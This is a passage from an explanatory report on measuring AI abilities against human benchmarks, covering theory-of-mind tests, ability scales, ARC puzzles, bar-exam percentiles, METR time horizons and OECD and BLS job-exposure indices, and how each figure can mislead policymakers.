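There has been a similar but longer dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, which matters for the OECD's social interaction scale. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one adapted for LLMs, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Researchers then ask the model what Sam believes is in the bag.

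In 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave 40 such tasks to GPT-4, which solved nearly all of them. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in LLMs as a by-product of their training. Tomer Ullman of Harvard University then made small changes to the stories and tested GPT-3.5 on them. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters, but the model still answered "chocolate". Mitchell reports that another group ran controlled variations and concluded that GPT-4 and other models relied on "shallow heuristics".

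The critics had shown that the original test was too easy to pass for the wrong reason, which left open whether a model could pass a better one. The version Kosinski published in 2024 added matched control stories, in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of every story. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. GPT-4 still solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to LLMs and to people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but avoided committing to an answer.

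Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found that newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 correctly answered some very demanding questions about other minds, where ordinary LLMs mostly failed. The transparent bag example is therefore poor evidence about a model of 2026. Zhou and colleagues warn that their result rests on only about 300 questions, because AI researchers have published few good tests of the ability. Success with short written stories also doesn't show that a system could follow what the people in a tense meeting want from one another, which is closer to what a reader would take "social interaction" to mean.

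### The opposite mistake

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) worry about cases like GPT-4's trouble with the faux pas test. Anthropocentric bias, the reverse of anthropomorphism, means holding a machine to human standards without good reason and so missing an ability it has in a different form.

Testers can underestimate an ability by overlooking an unrelated obstacle to showing it, a mistake Millière and Rathkopf call "auxiliary oversight". Because babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later psychologists thought that the babies knew but couldn't yet plan the search. Mitchell notes that some small language models similarly do poorly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign to sentences show that they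 can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The misjudged grid sizes in ConceptARC are another example.

The other error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a competence because its mechanism isn't human. A pocket calculator can multiply, even though it doesn't do it the way a schoolchild does. Someone could accuse Beger and colleagues of this error, since they marked models down for rules that people wouldn't use. But they say explicitly that an unintended rule isn't incorrect if it fits the examples, and that unhuman reasoning may be what scientists want when they look for patterns in proteins.

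A rule should lose credit only if it stops working. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code, which fitted every example but failed on the test grid. A rule that kept working on hundreds of new grids would deserve credit, however odd it was. The same standard seems right for a policy scale.

### Rating the tasks

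José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the *General Scales* paper, has long argued for measuring abilities instead of averaging test scores. He and his colleagues propose rating each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The OECD's metacognition scale used the same idea of demand levels.

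A system's level on a scale is then the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The usual formula for the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))),

where *d* is the demand, *θ* the system's level and *a* the slope, or how sharply success falls as demand rises. Take a system with *a* = 2 and *θ* = 3. It succeeds on 88% of questions at demand 2, on 50% at demand 3 and on 12% at demand 4.

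On a ten-question test with nine questions at demand 2 and one at demand 4, this system should score about 80%. With the proportions reversed, it should score about 20%, even though the system is unchanged and *θ* is still 3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. A headline that a model has "reached human level in reasoning" may therefore depend mostly on the choice of questions.

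Unlike most human-comparison scales, the method also makes predictions that can be checked. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from the demand ratings alone, which questions each of 15 LLMs would get right. The program used all the ratings together, not the formula above. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. It averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. An LLM trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69 on the same three tests.

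Human-readable ratings predict a machine's successes about as well as a black-box method does, and somewhat better on unfamiliar tasks. That advantage nearly vanished for o1, the strongest model in the study, where the scores on new benchmarks were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions. Microsoft's summary gives the method "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models like GPT-4o, but this looks like GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar tasks relabelled as accuracy, and an official who read only the summary would expect too much of the method.

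The scale is still based on people. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would very probably include somebody with the right answer, and at level 4 if it would take a group of 10,000. This unit describes the question, not how the machine answers it. They also found that three features unrelated to any ability predicted success fairly well by themselves: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. That supports Mitchell's suspicion about what many benchmarks measure.

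*A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, scores AI on categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built from patterns in people's test results. The categories include working memory and processing speed, both of which Zhou and colleagues consider uninformative about machines.

### Measuring how a system learns

François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a human intelligence test can end up measuring the developers' skill instead of the machine's, because developers can look at the questions, solve the problem themselves and write the solution into a program. He would instead test how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, which is how he defines intelligence, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. By this definition,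 if two systems play chess equally well, the one that needed a hundred practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed a hundred million.

The definition is attractive because it counts practice against the score, which an ordinary exam can't do for an LLM, but it is hard to apply. Mitchell recounts that in late 2024 an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC test, at an estimated computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues responded with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and in May 2025 reported that o3 scored 3% on it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that a system has to explore without instructions. People could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

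Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The software around a model can therefore change which model looks better at learning new skills, and a government that sees only one of these figures can't know whether it reflects the model or the setup.

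These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. They show less about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because outsiders don't know how much the models were trained on similar tasks. Beger and colleagues found preliminary signs that models had overfitted to the number codes used in both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, adapting to the format as well as to the problems. Chollet's definition would subtract that advantage, but calculating it would require the companies' training records.

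## How scores become percentiles, hours of work and exposed jobs

Ministers hear that a model is in the top 10% of law graduates, has an IQ of 136, can do a week's work or exposes a fifth of the workforce, but they rarely see its raw test score. Each of these claims combines the model's score with information about people, and can mislead even if the score is correct.

### The top 10% of whom?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The model scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The percentile for that score depends on the comparison group, and the "top 10%" came from people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July.

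In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez compared the same score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (original claim) | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

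The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 could stand in for a lawyer, because lawyers are people who passed the exam. GPT-4 was about average in this group overall but did poorly on the essays, which are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are. The exact numbers are open to dispute. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers behind the original percentile rejected Martínez's conclusion, and Martínez needed several statistical assumptions to estimate the figure for first-time candidates. The numbers also don't describe current models. But the choice of comparison group clearly made a large difference, as it would on Google DeepMind's percentile scale.

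An IQ score is a percentile in another form. Test publishers set the average of a reference group at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it. Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives models a puzzle test from Mensa Norway and uses human norms to convert the number of correct answers into an IQ score. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on that test, but only 116 on a similar one that had never appeared online. Among people, 136 is in the top 1% and 116 in about the top 14%. Training on the online test's questions may explain much of the difference, although the two tests could also differ in difficulty. Even without such contamination, a score would measure only how well a model solves puzzles, because nobody has established that these scores predict other mental work in LLMs as they do in people.

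Charts of "superhuman" performance usually show human performance as a horizontal line, which also needs a source. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons. Without knowing who the people were and whether they had the same instructions as the model, readers can't tell whether a model above the line has beaten experts or a few unmotivated volunteers.

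### How METR measures AI in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by task length. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

They first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks. The people had up to eight hours and earned more for speed or success. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task, then gave the tasks to the models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

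*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *h* the model's time horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%. This is the same kind of curve that Zhou and colleagues used for ability levels, with the logarithm of human time in place of a rated demand level. The added assumption is that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines in a regular way.

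The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that the model can be trusted with two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and its horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute.

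The half-minute is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish such figures. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort it. The 80% figure has a problem too. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon (METR, 2026). Still, the choice of success rate matters a great deal, since a company that checks every result might accept 50% while a hospital could not.

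### A working week, more or less

The latest time horizon is about one working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and noted in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of that length and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

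Estimates at this length are very uncertain. Early in 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November update added longer tasks, which should help, but METR had to estimate human times for those too.

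Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of the models had changed. *How to game the METR plot* objects that an important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning work. AI companies train their models heavily on these subjects, so a longer horizon may not carry over to other work.

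Human time may also measure difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

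The people METR timed are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between individuals would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, so the published figures underestimate AI in this respect, presumably because METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems much more reliable than the number of hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

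The biggest risk for policy is probably that readers forget what the tasks were. Completing a week's worth of programming with a checkable outcome is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model can do a week of a teacher's or a manager's work. METR acknowledges that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes an automatic check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

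### From capabilities to occupations

To estimate occupational exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do, economists need a list of what each job involves. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven exposure measures and shows that they use very different methods to link AI to these descriptions. Edward Felten and colleagues relied on crowd-sourced ratings of the abilities that jobs require, while Michael Webb matched the text of AI patents to job tasks.

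The best-known exposure scores come from a 2023 study led by OpenAI researchers, *GPTs are GPTs* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether an LLM tool would at least halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering quality. By this standard, 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed. The study measured potential time savings, so 50% exposure doesn't mean that AI could replace half of a worker's labor.

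*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published on 26 May 2026, compares the levels each occupation requires on the nine capability scales with the levels AI has reached. A smaller gap means higher exposure.

The OECD had already illustrated the idea with one of a teacher's tasks, adapting lessons and materials to pupils' different needs. It tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction. AI's ratings on these scales are 3, 2 and 2, so the gaps are 2, 2 and 3 levels.

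The published results suggest that the index adds such gaps across the nine domains, counting a surplus as zero:

*G* = Σ max(0, *required level* − *AI level*).

The results can't be average gaps. AI is rated 2 or 3 in every domain, so no gap can exceed 3, yet many of the results are higher. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and educational work, and 6.4 for community and social services. The formula would give the teacher's task alone a total of 7 from just three domains, more than the 5.8 for educational work from all nine. The requirements for whole occupations must therefore be considerably lower than those for this demanding task.

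The AI ratings behind the index are presumably those of November 2024, the only set the OECD had published by then. If so, the "current" AI in the index was 18 months old when the index appeared. No single system had all nine ratings, so even when the gap is zero, different systems may match different requirements. A file clerk's employer would still have to combine several systems into one that does the job.

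### What one more level would change

Adding the gaps makes the ranking sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Suppose AI is one level below what one job requires in each of five domains, and two levels below what another job requires in each of two domains. The totals are 5 and 4, so the first job looks safer. If AI gains one level in every domain, the totals fall to 0 and 2, and AI now meets all the requirements of the first job but not the second.

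The OECD's results also shift if AI's cognitive capabilities rise by one level. High exposure then spreads from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences, Wealth Professional reports. A new panel could well raise several of the cognitive ratings, so governments that use the current ranking may be preparing the wrong occupations.

Computing is probably the clearest case. The OECD's experts gave AI middling marks in 2024, so the index puts computing occupations one level below high exposure. But in METR's tests, AI now completes software tasks that take people a week. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which considers observed use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, puts web developers in its highest exposure category, according to TechInformed.

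The measures disagree most about law. On the OECD's index, legal work is among the least exposed to AI. In a task-based study by Michael Horrigan and a colleague, described in the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*, nearly all legal employment falls in the most exposed quarter. Physical work generally ranks low in that study, whereas food preparation is more exposed than law on the OECD's index.

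Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Lawyers spend much of their time on documents, and AI can speed up a lot of that work. But they also need judgement and social understanding at levels that the OECD's experts thought AI had not reached. A lawyer could therefore be highly exposed to AI assistance but far from being replaced, and a headline about "exposed jobs" would not distinguish between the two.

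### How stable the exposure scores are

Repeating these exercises doesn't always give similar results. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of the 2023 method in which three newer models rated the tasks. Average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6, and the models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental with physical work.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used another set of rating rules, and its three models gave occupations similar average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Clear rules may therefore fix much of the problem. The scores also had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 ones. But when the researchers compared only tasks that had passed a first check for physical work, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Much of the agreement with the 2023 scores apparently comes from the easy judgement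 that a chatbot can't do physical work.

Data on actual use are a useful check on exposure scores, but they measure adoption rather than capability. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption. In most occupations where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that usage figures can severely understate what AI can do where organisations are slow to adopt it, as many law firms may be.

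Employment data give the OECD's ranking some support. Levanon compared exposure scores with American employment and found that clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. One of the two exposure indices he tested was positively correlated with job growth, at +0.28. This pattern fits the OECD's low gap for office work better than it fits indices that put lawyers and analysts near the top. But the period was short, and interest rates and much else also affected hiring. In surveys across 14 countries, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* found no widespread displacement by AI so far.

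### Where governments use these figures

The best-documented official use of these scores is at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In slides on its method, the BLS explains that it used Felten's scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. Its staff then studied these occupations with other evidence before adjusting their employment projections. Choosing which occupations to study is a sensible use of an uncertain measure. Employment in 18 occupations that the BLS had flagged fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

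In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published AI exposure categories for individual occupations, with 206 in the highest. It combined five sources, three based on what AI could do and two on observed use. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), it warns that a category is not an estimate of adoption or worker replacement, and notes that the categories are relative, so a "high" job is only more exposed than other jobs. The three sources on what AI could do reflect the technology of mid-2023 at the latest, so a student who looks up a career in late 2026 may see a category based partly on what GPT-4 could do.

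METR's chart has also reached governments. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers.

Lund and colleagues found that studies written for policymakers kept using the 2023 exposure scores without the later corrections. Researchers have also applied the scores outside the United States, although O*NET describes American jobs. A Danish study had to leave out occupations with no clear match, and a British one had to assume that similar job titles meant similar work. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) instead classifies tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The International Labour Organization also cautions that results vary widely with the method. According to its *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older measures identified low-paid routine work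 as exposed, while recent ones identify analysts and managers.

No government is known to have made a decision because it misread a figure in any of these documented uses. That is only mildly reassuring, since governments seldom publish which figure led to a decision. The most likely mistake would be to treat "exposed" as "in need of help". Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre and colleagues estimate in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* that 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers are better placed than most to change jobs. If a retraining programme were offered to all 37.1 million, most of its places would go to these people. Only about one place in six would go to the 6.1 million who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative workers.
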